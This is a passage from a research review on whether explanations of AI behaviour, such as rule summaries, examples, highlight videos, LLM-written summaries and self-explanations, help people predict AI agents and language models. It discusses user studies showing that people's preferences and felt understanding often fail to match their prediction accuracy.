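The first experiment had 45 participants without diabetes, who imagined that they were patients. A third saw advice with rules, a third saw advice with examples, and a third saw advice alone. Everyone chose a dose in each of 18 situations. The advice was always right, but nobody told the participants so or asked them to study the explanations. They then read 30 new situations without advice. For each one, they predicted what the system would recommend and picked which of the three facts had determined the recommendation. Guessing would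 get 50 percent right on the first task and 33 percent on the second.

People who had seen rules named the decisive fact more often than people who had seen examples or no explanation. Examples didn't make people detectably better at this than no explanation did. Neither format significantly improved prediction (p = 0.264 for the differences among the three groups).

On a questionnaire, people given rules rated their understanding of the system higher than people given no explanations did, while people given examples did not reliably differ from either group. These ratings did not correlate with how many predictions people got right (r = −0.007). Within the rule group, people who felt they understood the system better tended to predict it less accurately (r = −0.46), but the group was too small to establish a real relationship.

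Naming the decisive fact did not go with better prediction, which is odd because each fact changes the dose in only one direction. Someone who knows that a short night decided the advice only has to remember that lack of sleep raises the dose. The task may have been too easy to show a benefit. People without any explanation already named nearly 70 percent of the decisive facts, and van der Waa and colleagues suspect that the advice was intuitive. Participants also said afterwards that they found it hard to apply the explanations to new situations, and some wanted to know why a rule existed.

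Each group also had only 15 people, so a comparison of two groups is likely to detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more. The experiment could have missed a smaller benefit that would still matter to an overseer, so its result is weak evidence that rules don't help people predict an AI agent.

It is weaker still as evidence about rule summaries, because each explanation covered a single decision. For the delivery robot, such an explanation might be that it stopped because the cleaner was 1.5 metres away and would have driven on if the cleaner had been more than two metres away, from which a reader learns nothing about the battery. In the insulin experiment, people saw the six conditions piecemeal over 18 situations and then had to predict from memory. A rule summary would put all six on one page that the reader could keep. In the study by Rawshan and colleagues, people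 who used a decision tree did much better when it stayed on screen. People who saw examples may have been at a particular disadvantage, because inferring a threshold from cases on either side of it takes time.

### Following advice that is wrong one time in three

In the second experiment, van der Waa and colleagues gave 45 new participants the faulty adviser. On a day at 28 degrees, for example, it ignored the heat, which should have counted towards a higher dose. Its advice was right two times in three. During the 18 learning situations, participants found out after each choice whether they had been right. They then chose doses for 30 new situations, this time with the advice and its explanation in view.

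People who were given rules or examples followed the advice more often than people who were given no explanation. The effect was clear for examples (p < 0.001) but borderline for rules (p = 0.049), where it depended on excluding one person who had followed the advice only a third of the time. Examples did not persuade people significantly more than rules did (p = 0.068), and neither format significantly improved people's decisions (p = 0.192).

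The example group made slightly more correct decisions than the others, but this need not mean that the examples helped anyone recognise bad advice. Suppose an explanation makes people 15 percentage points more likely to follow advice, whether it is right or wrong. Their accuracy then rises by 15 points on the two thirds of cases where the advice is right and falls by 15 points on the other third. Overall it rises by

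(2/3 × 15) − (1/3 × 15) = 5 points.

People who uncritically followed more of the advice would therefore make slightly better decisions with this adviser, and worse ones with an adviser that was usually wrong. To find out whether an explanation improves judgement, researchers need to count how often people accept right advice and wrong advice separately, but the main analysis in this experiment counted them together.

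People also misjudged how reliable the adviser was. In the second experiment, they estimated its accuracy at 75 percent on average, although they had just seen it fail in a third of the learning situations. In the first experiment, where it was always right but they received no feedback, the average estimate was also 75 percent. They could not judge their own performance either. Their ratings of how well they could tell good advice from bad correlated only weakly with their correct decisions (0.15), and even that correlation may be due to chance.

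### Predicting a nutrition adviser and using it

Buçinca and colleagues simulated a nutrition adviser that explained its judgement of a meal's fat content with either four similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

The researchers describe the ingredient list as an explanation by general rules, but it does not state a condition and the behaviour that follows. A reader who sees "nuts, cream cheese, cake" has to supply the rule that these foods are fatty. The equivalent for the delivery robot would be a note that it had detected a person and a wet floor, without saying what it does in response. The study therefore comes closer to comparing similar cases with a list of evidence than with rules.

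In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answers, and in the other, 102 people gave their own answers. Of those 102, 65 saw the AI's recommendations with explanations, 19 saw the recommendations alone, and 18 had no help. Everyone who saw explanations got examples for 12 meals and ingredients for another 12. The AI made mistakes on a quarter of the meals.

| Task and measure | Examples | Ingredients |
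|---|---|---|
| Predicting: correct overall | 64% | 64% |
| Predicting: correct when the explanation contained a mistake | 40% | 41% |
| Predicting: trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Predicting: share who preferred this AI | 62% | 38% |
| Deciding: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Deciding: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Deciding: trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
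| Deciding: share who preferred this AI | 37% | 63% |

The prediction task would have misled a designer about people's trust and preferences as well as their performance. People doing that task trusted and preferred the examples, whereas people making their own decisions trusted and preferred the ingredient lists. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results.

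Whether examples would lead to better decisions overall than ingredient lists depends on how often the AI adviser is wrong. Examples did 15 points better when the AI was wrong and 3 points worse when it was right. If the AI is wrong in a share e of cases, the two break even when 15e = 3(1 − e), so e is one sixth. With a more reliable adviser, ingredient lists would do slightly better. However, the three-point loss could be due to chance, so the true break-even point may be lower or may not exist.

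People were 46 percent accurate with no AI, 68 percent with recommendations alone, and 74 percent when either kind of explanation was added. Someone who copied every recommendation would have scored about 75 percent, so even with explanations people were no more accurate than the AI.

### Why the prediction test did not foretell the decisions

Buçinca and colleagues attribute the contrast to effort. People who have to predict the AI must study the explanation because they have little else to go on, while people who are given a recommendation can accept it without reading the explanation. In the prediction experiment, people rated the ingredient lists as more demanding than the examples (2.94 against 2.79 on a five-point scale). The researchers suspect that people who were free to skip this work did so and relied on the recommendation. These people may also have taken the more demanding explanation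 as a sign of a more competent AI.

A small follow-up gives this account some support. Eleven people made their own decisions while thinking aloud, which presumably forced them to consider the explanations. Eight preferred the examples and ten found them easier to understand, as in the prediction experiment. But many participants accepted wrong recommendations more often with examples, though they said examples made errors easier to spot. This contradicts the larger experiment, but 11 people, mostly graduate students, are too few to be strong evidence against it.

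The two tasks also differed in that only the people predicting the AI saw the true fat content of each meal. When the AI's explanation contained a mistake, these people were right only about 40 percent of the time, which is worse than chance, evidently because many expected the AI to give the true answer. The 64 percent score therefore partly reflects how willing people were to predict an error, and the format of the explanation may have had little effect on that.

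### Prediction, naming the rule and felt understanding

The insulin experiment found that people can get better at naming what drives a system without getting reliably better at predicting it. Baer and colleagues found the opposite gap in their task with highlighted curves, where about half of those who predicted well could not state the pattern the AI used. A wrong description was therefore poor evidence that someone couldn't predict. When the highlighting was fully accurate, though, a correct description was good evidence that someone could, because 12 of the 14 people who gave one also predicted well.

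People's sense of how well they understood the AI was a poor guide to their accuracy. In the group with fully accurate highlighting, ratings of the explanations had a weak to moderate correlation with accuracy (0.28 to 0.43 across the five statements). In the other three groups, the correlations were mostly near zero. Even with accurate highlighting, the ratings were uninformative among people who got fewer than 16 of the 20 test cases right, so those who understood the AI least could not have learned this from their own impression. These comparisons involve small groups, and the researchers had not planned them in advance.

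Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, compared ratings with performance across more explanation formats. They randomly assigned 286 people to one of eight conditions and asked them 14 multiple-choice questions about imaginary people's preferences and actions. A virtual assistant suggested an answer to each question and was wrong on five. One group saw a decision tree with three true-or-false checks, and another saw three short past cases with their answers. Other groups saw explanations such as probabilities or a sentence about the most relevant fact, and one group saw no explanation. The researchers wrote all the explanations, and when the assistant was wrong, the explanation supported the wrong answer.

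People rated how explanatory each format was on a scale from 30 to 210. Past cases scored 172, the decision tree 164, no explanation 158 and a table of probabilities 145. The low score for probabilities was reliable, but the gap between cases and the tree was not. Accuracy, trust and the number of suggestions people accepted did not differ detectably between any of the eight conditions. Across all participants, ratings of the explanations correlated fairly strongly with trust (0.56) but weakly with accuracy (0.15).

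This is the largest of these comparisons between a rule-like format and examples, and it found no difference in people's decisions. It did not test whether people could predict the assistant. Participants also believed that a different assistant answered each question, so they had no reason to learn how any one assistant behaved. The questions called for common sense, so people may have had little need for an explanation.

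*The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) tested three kinds of explanation on people who accepted or rejected loan applications with an AI's help. Compared with lists of important features and descriptions of what would change the outcome, rules received the highest ratings for satisfaction and simplicity and led to the most confident decisions, but they did not significantly improve performance. Descriptions of what would change the outcome helped performance more, although people liked them less. A preference for one format, whether for rules over other explanations or for text over video, is therefore weak evidence that the format helps.

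### When examples warn people

The examples in the insulin experiments showed only advice that was correct, even when the adviser was wrong a third of the time. A reader could see why the adviser gave its advice, but not that it had failed in a similar case. Examples that include failures can have a very different effect.

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people to judge either whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year or which of five professions matched an online biography. Each person first judged 16 cases alone, then judged them again with an AI's answer and an explanation. For half the cases, the explanation showed how much each feature, such as age or a particular word, had contributed to the AI's answer. For the other half, it showed two similar cases, with both the AI's answer and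 the true answer. The researchers deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong, six of the 16.

On these wrong cases, feature weights did clear damage. People had got 31 of 78 such decisions right on their own, but only 16 after seeing the AI's answer and the weights. With examples, the number fell only from 38 to 34. Adding up the detailed results for both tasks shows what made the difference:

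| What the two examples showed | Right decisions when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|
| The AI had been wrong on both | 20 of 23 |
| The AI had been wrong on one | 5 of 22 |
| The AI had been right on both | 9 of 33 |

Two examples of the AI failing on similar cases were a strong warning, and in this experiment they never appeared beside a correct answer from the AI. One failure was apparently too weak a warning. When both examples showed the AI succeeding, people accepted most of its mistakes.

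People's comments suggest two further reasons why examples did better. Feature weights were hard to ignore and made some people doubt a correct first impression, especially when highlighted words covered the biography. With examples, people could read the case first. People could also learn something new from examples. One person recognised that an organisation mentioned in an example had to do with teaching, and changed their guess from "psychologist" to "teacher".

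Examples may also have helped less than feature weights when the AI was right and people had first been wrong. People ended up with the right answer in 26 of 42 such decisions with examples and in 25 of 35 with feature weights, a difference small enough to be chance. The study was exploratory, most participants had experience with machine learning, and thinking aloud may have made them more careful than ordinary users. It also compared examples with feature weights, not rules, so it doesn't show that a rule would have misled people in the same way.

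The contrast with the insulin adviser suggests the choice of examples matters as much as the format. If an overseer sees two past scenes in which the delivery robot misjudged the distance to a person in a dark corridor, they should doubt its plan for another dark corridor. Two scenes in which it passed safely should make them trust the plan more, even if the robot usually fails there. But the insulin and income studies differed in many other ways, so an experiment would have to use the same adviser and vary only whether the examples include its errors. Someone would also need to know the right answer in the past cases, which is easier for incomes than for many of an agent's decisions.

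Better decisions after an explanation don't prove that people learned from its content. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses an experiment in which people tried to detect deceptive texts. Seeing two similar examples improved their decisions, as did highlighting the words that mattered to the AI, but so did highlighting random words.

### Confidence after an explanation

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, showed people an AI's advice and then an explanation, to separate the effects of the two. They asked 27 people to find the missing panel in visual pattern puzzles. People chose an answer and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They could revise both after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing the explanation, which was either a paragraph written by a language model or a saliency map.

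| Stage | Correct answers | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before any help | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

People became more accurate after seeing the AI's answer, but their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, which did not make them any more accurate. This is a small case of false confidence, since the rise was a fifth of a point on the scale. Everybody saw an explanation at the last stage, so some of the rise may come from looking at the puzzle a third time. A group given extra time but no explanation would settle this.

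Explanations did help in another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, in which 80 people answered logic questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI that was right on 60 percent of them. People who saw only the AI's answers got 48.5 percent right and corrected 27.5 percent of its mistakes. Those who also saw explanations written by a language model got 72.5 percent right and corrected 47.5 percent of the mistakes. A verbal argument may be easier to check in words than a visual pattern, but that can't be the whole reason, because people who saw explanations written by human experts got only 55.5 percent right.

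Other recent evidence on confidence is mixed. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), people labelled news texts before and after seeing an AI's answer and explanation. Their confidence rose by about half a point, while their agreement with the reference labels stayed at about 50 percent. They saw the answer and the explanation together, so either could have raised their confidence. Detailed explanations did not raise confidence significantly more than brief ones.

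By contrast, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment with about 200 people in which explanations had no effect on confidence. Mean ratings on a seven-point scale were 5.78 without an explanation, 5.70 with an explanation of the AI's verdict, and 5.78 with an explanation of its uncertainty. People were only slightly more confident when the advice was right than when it was wrong.

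An explanation can also change what people check without changing how sure they are. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) describes a test of an AI that suggests changes to hospital shift plans. Participants welcomed its explanations, but accepted no more of its advice and were no more confident with explanations than without. Eye tracking showed that they spent more time looking at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were deciding about. Someone who has to approve the delivery robot's route could likewise read why the robot chose it and not check the map.

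## A written summary against a highlight video

People who read reasons for single decisions or watch highlight clips have to work out for themselves how the system behaves in general. A language model can do some of this work by reading records of an agent's behaviour and describing the patterns in words. *From Actions to Words* presents one such system, SySLLM, and compares its summaries with videos from HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which picks varied clips of the moments when, by the agent's own estimates, its choice matters most.

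### From game records to a chosen summary

The comparison used a small grid game called Unlock, in which an agent must find a key and open a door within 70 steps. SySLLM summarises an agent in five steps:

1. The agent plays 50 games.
2. A program with fixed rules translates each observation and action into words. An entry might describe a locked door ahead and a key to the left, followed by "move forward".
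3. A language model, GPT-4 Turbo, receives these records with a description of the game and instructions to look for recurring patterns.
4. The language model writes ten summaries, which differ because its output is partly random.
5. Another model converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. SySLLM averages the ten lists and picks the summary that ranks fifth in closeness to the average.

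If φ(Tᵢ) is the embedding of summary i, its distance from the average is

dᵢ = ‖φ(Tᵢ) − [φ(T₁) + … + φ(T₁₀)] ÷ 10‖.

Summaries close to the average tend to be general, while distant ones contain more detail about particular situations, so the fifth is a compromise. But this step doesn't check the summaries against the records, so if all ten contain the same mistake, the chosen one does too.

The result reads much like a rule summary. One agent, which has a wide view of the grid and was trained to open the door quickly, "consistently turns towards the nearest key or door". A short-sighted agent, which sees only a three-by-three area, supposedly follows the wall on its right until it meets an obstacle. The summary describes the behaviour of a third agent, which moves at random, as unstructured.

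A summary can be based only on what the captions describe. If the captions for the delivery robot left out whether the floor was wet, the language model could not detect that the robot avoids wet floors, though a viewer might notice this in a video.

### What the experts confirmed

Six graduate students who train such agents checked the summaries of eight agents, two of which played Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. For each agent, three experts watched a two-minute video and wrote their own summary, following much the same instructions as the language model. The researchers then split all the summaries into single claims and calculated two scores:

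- Recall is the share of an expert's claims that the machine-written summary also contains.
- Precision is the share of the machine-written claims that an expert confirmed.

A partial match counted as half a match. Mean recall was 0.840 and mean precision was 0.839. For comparison, a summary with ten claims would have a precision of 0.85 if an expert confirmed eight, partly confirmed one and rejected one.

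One agent crosses a grid to reach a green goal. All three experts rejected the summary's claim that this agent frequently checks for walls in its path and on neighbouring squares. Perhaps the captions mentioned walls so often that the language model mistakenly concluded that the agent checks for them.

These scores are only a rough measure of truth. An expert who has seen two minutes of play can't confirm a true claim about behaviour that the video doesn't show, and may accept a false one that sounds plausible. The experts also agreed on a label only 70 percent of the time. For the agent with the wide view, the summary covered half of one expert's claims and 92 percent of another's.

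Admoni and colleagues print the full summary of that agent, and some of its claims are possible to check without a video.

| Claim in the summary | What the researchers report |
|---|---|
| The analysis covers 70 games | SySLLM recorded 50 games |
| The agent has a limited range of perception | It sees every square in a half-circle ahead |
| There is no evidence that the agent gets stuck | It failed to open the door in 7 percent of 500 test games |

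The figure of 70 may come from the limit on steps. The claim about perception may come from the prompt, which asked the language model to work out the agent's field of vision and suggested that the agent might see only part of the grid. The short-sighted agent's summary makes a nearly identical claim, so the claim can't help a reader tell the two agents apart, although vision is the main difference between them. The summary also describes no failures in which the agent gets stuck, although 50 games would include three or four on average.

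A claim can also be acceptable to experts but useless for prediction. Nobody can do better than guess the next move of an agent that acts at random. Yet the summary of the random agent in Crafter lists "Predictable Behavior" among its main points, apparently because the agent plays badly in every game. This summary had the highest precision of the eight, at 0.929.

### A false sentence and an unrepresentative clip

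Suppose the delivery robot once slowed at a corner because a person was standing there, and a language model writes that the robot slows at corners. A reader who believes this will be wrong at every empty corner. If five of 20 test cases are empty corners and the reader is 90 percent sure each time, these errors alone add 5 × 0.81 ÷ 20, or about 0.20, to the Brier score.

A clip of the same event may be just as unrepresentative, but it is accurate and shows the person. If a viewer is equally sure but expects the robot to slow down only at the one test corner that resembles the clip, this adds about 0.04. Clips can still mislead viewers as much as a false sentence if viewers generalise from them. In the experiment by Frost and colleagues, many people who had seen an agent succeed from its usual room expected it to succeed from others. But a clip gives viewers details that might correct the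 mistake, which a sentence stating only the conclusion does not.

Some false sentences in a summary probably do little harm. The experts rejected the claim that the agent "checks" for walls, but an agent that turns at a wall behaves the same whether or not it checks, so the claim hardly affects what a reader would predict.

In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested whether people notice false content and whether it harms their predictions. Their 29 participants predicted the next move of an agent in a simulated search for disaster victims, first without help and then with an explanation of its current move. The best machine-written explanations came from a language model given the relevant path through a decision tree that imitated the agent. With these, the odds of a correct prediction were about four times as high as with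 no explanation, and participants did about as well as with a human expert's explanations.

People could not reliably tell which explanations contained false information. False content also had no significant effect on their accuracy, but this is weak evidence that it is harmless. The study was small, and each explanation covered a single move, so a false detail could make only one prediction wrong, while a false general statement can affect every prediction it applies to.

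Zhang and colleagues also checked GPT-4's explanations by hand and found a kind of error that matters for SySLLM. Some of the simulated agents explored every room before they cleared any rubble. In 20 situations, their current move fitted both this strategy and the more obvious one of clearing rubble as soon as they found it. GPT-4 identified the agents' strategy 18 times when its explanations were based on a decision path. It never did so when they were based on sampled records of what the agents saw and did, because it defaulted to the more obvious strategy. SySLLM also works from such records, though from many more of them, so it could make the same mistake about an agent with an unusual strategy, which is the kind of agent for which an overseer most needs a summary.

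### Most people preferred the text

The user study in *From Actions to Words* had 192 participants after the researchers excluded those who failed attention checks or finished implausibly fast. Each watched a two-minute video of one agent playing whole games, then rated a written summary and a highlight video of that agent on eight qualities, such as clarity and usefulness. The written summary received higher ratings on all eight, and 75.5 percent of participants preferred it.

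The set-up may have favoured the text. One of the eight questions asked whether the summary gave insights beyond those in the first video, and another asked whether people would rather have the summary than just that video. A person who has just watched two minutes of play gets something new from text but mostly similar footage from highlights. One participant liked that the text explained why the agent turned at seemingly random corners. But the language model had only records of the agent's observations, actions and rewards, so any reason it gave was an inference.

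In the next task, each person used only one of the two formats to match summaries of the three Unlock agents to short videos. Both groups did better than guessing, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the formats for any agent.

The formats may still differ in how well they work, because the study could easily have missed a ten-point advantage for text or video. About 96 people used each format. If roughly 70 percent of them chose correctly, the margin of error on the difference would be about 13 percentage points either way.

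The text also included performance figures, as the prompt required, which the highlights did not state. For example, the agent with the wide view usually finishes in 15 to 25 steps, according to its summary. A reader can use this to pick the video of the fastest agent without knowing how it chooses a move. The comparison would be fairer if the same figures appeared beneath the highlight video.

No one had to predict an action, either. A reader can guess from the sentence about the nearest key or door what the agent will do when it can see one, but not how it searches when it can't. To find out which format helps an overseer more, researchers would have to show people new grids and ask them to predict the agent's next move.

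For the short-sighted agent, people who read the text were more confident in their answers than people who watched the highlights (p = 0.0008), but not detectably more accurate. This is a warning sign of false confidence, but it doesn't show that the readers were miscalibrated. If the viewers were right 70 percent of the time but felt only 50 percent sure, for example, somewhat higher confidence would match the readers' accuracy better. The readers may also have been slightly more accurate, by less than the study could detect.

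### Preferring one format and predicting better with another

Other studies have asked people both which format they like and what an agent will do next. The motorway experiment, in which a decision tree led to more correct predictions than English text, is especially useful because every format described the same policy. *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2024) combined accuracy and confidence in its main score. Each right answer added the person's stated confidence, from 0.2 to 1, and each wrong answer subtracted it. The final score was the change in the total over four questions after people received a description, so it could range from −8 to 8.

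The tree improved this score by an estimated 2.5 points more than simplified English did, and program code by 1.4 points more. Yet people rated simplified English as more useful than either, and found program code the hardest format to use.

*Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025) describes a similar conflict. People preferred explanations in ordinary language to decision trees. They also worked faster with the ordinary-language explanations, but made more consecutive mistakes. A tree may make it easier for people to see why the last decision was wrong and correct their understanding of the agent.

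In the search for disaster victims, people had no reliable preference between explanations based on a decision path and those based on sampled records, although their odds of a correct prediction were about 14 times as high with the path-based ones. Some participants told Zhang and colleagues that a record-based explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy, but they still liked it at least as much as the path-based one. Overall, participants reliably preferred the human expert's explanations to the best machine-written ones, even though they predicted about equally well with both.

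The preference for SySLLM's text may still matter, because an overseer is more likely to read a summary in a format they like.

### Feeling able to predict a system

Preference is a very indirect sign of whether people can predict a system. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) presents a more direct measure, a questionnaire with six statements such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give." People rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7, and their score is the average.

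To compare this score with accuracy, the researchers showed 200 people 20 decisions by a program that labels restaurant reviews as positive or negative by adding up a score for each word. Half of the decisions were wrong. For example, the program labelled "Wasn't good..." as positive. The participants then predicted the program's decisions on new reviews and filled in the questionnaire.

Their sense of predictability had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.05). The two also responded to different things:

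| Comparison | Sense of predictability | Accuracy of predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions explained by heat maps instead of bar charts | Higher | No detectable difference |
| Random noise added to the word scores | No detectable difference | Lower |
| People who trusted the program more | Higher | Lower |

The heat maps and bar charts showed the same information about which words mattered, so changing the presentation was enough to make people feel better able to predict the program. The result for noise is less certain because only 25 people saw each noisy version, so a small drop in their ratings could have gone unnoticed.

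When Schuff and colleagues adjusted for trust, time spent and other factors, people who rated the program more predictable did predict it somewhat better (p = 0.01). Trust may have hidden this relationship in the simple correlation, because people who trusted the program more also rated it more predictable but predicted it less well. Without such adjustments, a high rating is almost no help in judging whether someone can predict the program.

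The questionnaire did better in an earlier test with 200 other people, in which an imaginary system sorted coloured shapes into two classes. Scores differed clearly between versions of the system that the researchers had designed to be more or less predictable. Schuff and colleagues suggest that familiarity explains the contrast. People already have opinions about whether a review is positive, and they may mistake those opinions for knowledge of the program. They have to consider what they have learned from the examples when deciding whether a blue circle belongs to class A, because they have no prior opinion about it.

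Games with keys and doors are closer to the restaurant reviews. Most people would expect an agent to head for the nearest key before reading or watching anything, and a summary that confirms this may make them feel able to predict the agent while adding little to what they already assumed. Common sense is a poor guide when an agent behaves oddly, and a language model that fills gaps with sensible behaviour could reinforce the reader's mistaken expectations.

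## Predicting language models from published rules, self-explanations and past answers

People may also need to predict what a language model will do. Someone who uses one at work needs to know which requests it will handle well, which it will refuse and which of its answers to check. They can go by its past answers, its explanations of those answers, or the rules its developer has published. Past answers are examples, and published rules are a kind of rule summary. An explanation describes a single case but may imply a rule about others.

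### Generalising from one answer to another

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) measured how a single answer changes people's beliefs about a language model. Each participant estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer one question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law and chemistry to logic puzzles.

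For most random pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one did not change people's expectations about the other. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would change them. Given a pair that changed people's beliefs and one that didn't, BERT ranks the two correctly about 81 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, so people's generalisations are fairly regular. For example, a wrong answer about chemistry tends to change what people expect on a question about metabolism, but a right answer about a television comedy doesn't affect what they expect in arithmetic. BERT also predicts that people revise their beliefs more readily after a wrong answer than after a right one.

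Predicting a model from its past answers resembles prediction from remembered cases, and it fails when questions that look similar to people differ in difficulty for the model. Llama-2 70B, for example, kept track of who was playing where in a puzzle about a football match, then failed on a puzzle with almost the same wording. It also calculated an economic quantity correctly but got a basic sum wrong. In both cases, people who saw the right answer became more confident that the model would answer the other question correctly.

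A model that knows more can therefore make more mistakes in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can only do arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable calculus. If people use the first model only for arithmetic, it makes no mistakes. If they conclude that the second model is good at all mathematics and ask it equal numbers of questions of all three kinds, it gets a third of them wrong.

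To test whether this happens with real models, the researchers scored each prediction as

y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b).

Here y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, b is the person's belief that it will answer correctly, and α is the weight on the model's errors. An α of 1 suits someone who would use the model whenever they think it more than 50 percent likely to be right. An α of 99 suits someone who would use it only above 99 percent. The researchers rescaled the average so that the highest possible score is 1. These are the results for four of the eight models:

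| Model | Score if people use it above 50 percent | Score if people use it above 99 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 ranked first of the eight models when errors were penalized lightly and last when they were penalized heavily. The researchers conclude that larger models can induce false confidence, but the evidence is weaker than the ranking suggests, because the scores use BERT's estimates of what people would believe and the differences in the last column are tiny. With an α of 99, the score depends almost entirely on the questions that the model got wrong. GPT-4's score of 0.379 means that people would, on average, have given it a little over a 60 percent chance of answering those questions correctly. The figure for Alpaca is only one or two percentage points lower.

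It is clearer that people would have failed to foresee many errors by each of these eight models. The models are now old, and current ones make far fewer mistakes on such questions. The remaining mistakes may be harder to anticipate because people see fewer examples of them.

### Testing an explanation on related questions

A person who sees only a model's answer has to guess how the model reached it. An explanation might tell them, but only if it describes how the model really decides. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) proposed a test for this in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, which is to check whether a reader can use the explanation to predict the model's answers to related questions. They call this property of an explanation counterfactual simulatability.

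In one of their examples, a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to answer "yes" for penguins too. The table adds three invented questions, and the answers it gives to all four questions are also invented.

| Related question | What the explanation implies | What the model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Can penguins fly? | Yes | No |
| Can ostriches fly? | Yes | No |
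| Can sparrows fly? | Yes | Yes |
| Can bats fly? | Nothing | Yes |

An explanation's precision is the share of correct predictions among the questions for which it implies an answer. Here that is one in three, because the explanation implies no answer to the question about bats. Generality is one minus the average similarity between the questions the explanation covers, so an explanation that applies to very different questions scores higher.

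Readers in this test must follow the explanation where it applies, even if they know penguins can't fly. Precision therefore measures what an explanation implies, which may differ from what a sensible reader would predict. Someone who ignored the explanation in the table and expected the model to answer correctly would get all three predictions right.

Chen and colleagues used this method on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. People predicted the models' answers to yes-or-no questions that require several pieces of general knowledge. Precision was about 77 percent for GPT-3.5 and 81 to 84 percent for GPT-4, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In one failure, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich in Casablanca, explaining that people in Morocco rarely eat pork. But when asked whether pork belly is hard to find there, it answered "no".

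The researchers also asked people to rate how plausible each explanation was, based on its facts and logic. These ratings had almost no correlation with precision (about 0.02), so overseers who find an explanation convincing have little reason to think it will help them predict the model's other answers.

No comparison group saw the original question and answer without the explanation. That answer, or people's knowledge of the topic, may largely explain the precision of around 80 percent, so the experiment can't show how much the explanations helped.

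### More confidence with little gain in accuracy

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, made the missing comparison between predictions with and without a model's explanations. They showed 28 people GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and asked them to predict its answer to a changed version. In the first phase, people saw only the answer, and in the second they also saw GPT-4's explanation. The researchers changed the questions in seven ways and tested 100 predictions for each type of change.

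| How the researchers changed the question | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Added background facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replaced a key term | 76% | 80% |
| Changed a word such as "some" or "all" | 82% | 84% |
| Reversed an assumption | 36% | 40% |
| Had GPT-3.5 write a related question | 56% | 54% |
| Had GPT-4 write a related question | 46% | 47% |
| Had Llama-3.3 write a related question | 58% | 58% |
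| All | 61.4% | 63.4% |

Overall, accuracy was only two percentage points higher with explanations, a gain that could easily be due to chance. Yet participants' mean confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some of that rise may come from practice or a second look, because the explanations always came in the second phase, but this is still one of the clearest cases of false confidence in research on predicting AI systems.

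People's comments help to explain this. Explanations helped when they contained a criterion that applied directly to the new question. For example, one explanation mentioned programmes that give eligible children free school lunches, and a participant used this to predict the answer to a question about how many children are guaranteed lunch. In other cases, a convincing detail led people to abandon a correct first guess. One participant read a comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs, and concluded that GPT-4 would also judge police work dangerous. When the new question reversed a condition that the explanation hadn't addressed, people remained unsure.

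In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to judge how likely a language model's answer was to be right, which is a different task from predicting the answer. People tended to overestimate the model's accuracy when they read its ordinary explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate, and did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones, as Koch (2026) notes in a review of this research, *Beyond the Steeper Curve*.

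Steyvers and colleagues reduced the problem by changing the wording of the explanations. A language model assigns probabilities to its possible answers, and these are often a reasonable guide to whether it is right. When the explanations expressed more doubt about less probable answers, people's confidence matched the model's accuracy better, and they could more easily tell right answers from wrong ones. An overseer might benefit in the same way from an explanation that includes how reliably it predicts what the model does in other cases, but this experiment didn't test that.

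### Explanations tested on other language models

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so many researchers now use language models in place of human readers. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested the explanations of 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model made a yes-or-no judgement about a described case, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained it. Five other models then predicted its judgement on a second case that differed in at most two features, first without the explanation and then with it. The study used 7,000 such pairs of cases.

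The main measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

If a predictor is right 70 percent of the time without the explanation and 80 percent with it, the explanation has raised accuracy by 10 of a possible 30 points, or about 33 percent of the possible gain. Across the 18 models, this share ranged from 11 to 37 percent, and accuracy rose by 4 to 11 percentage points.

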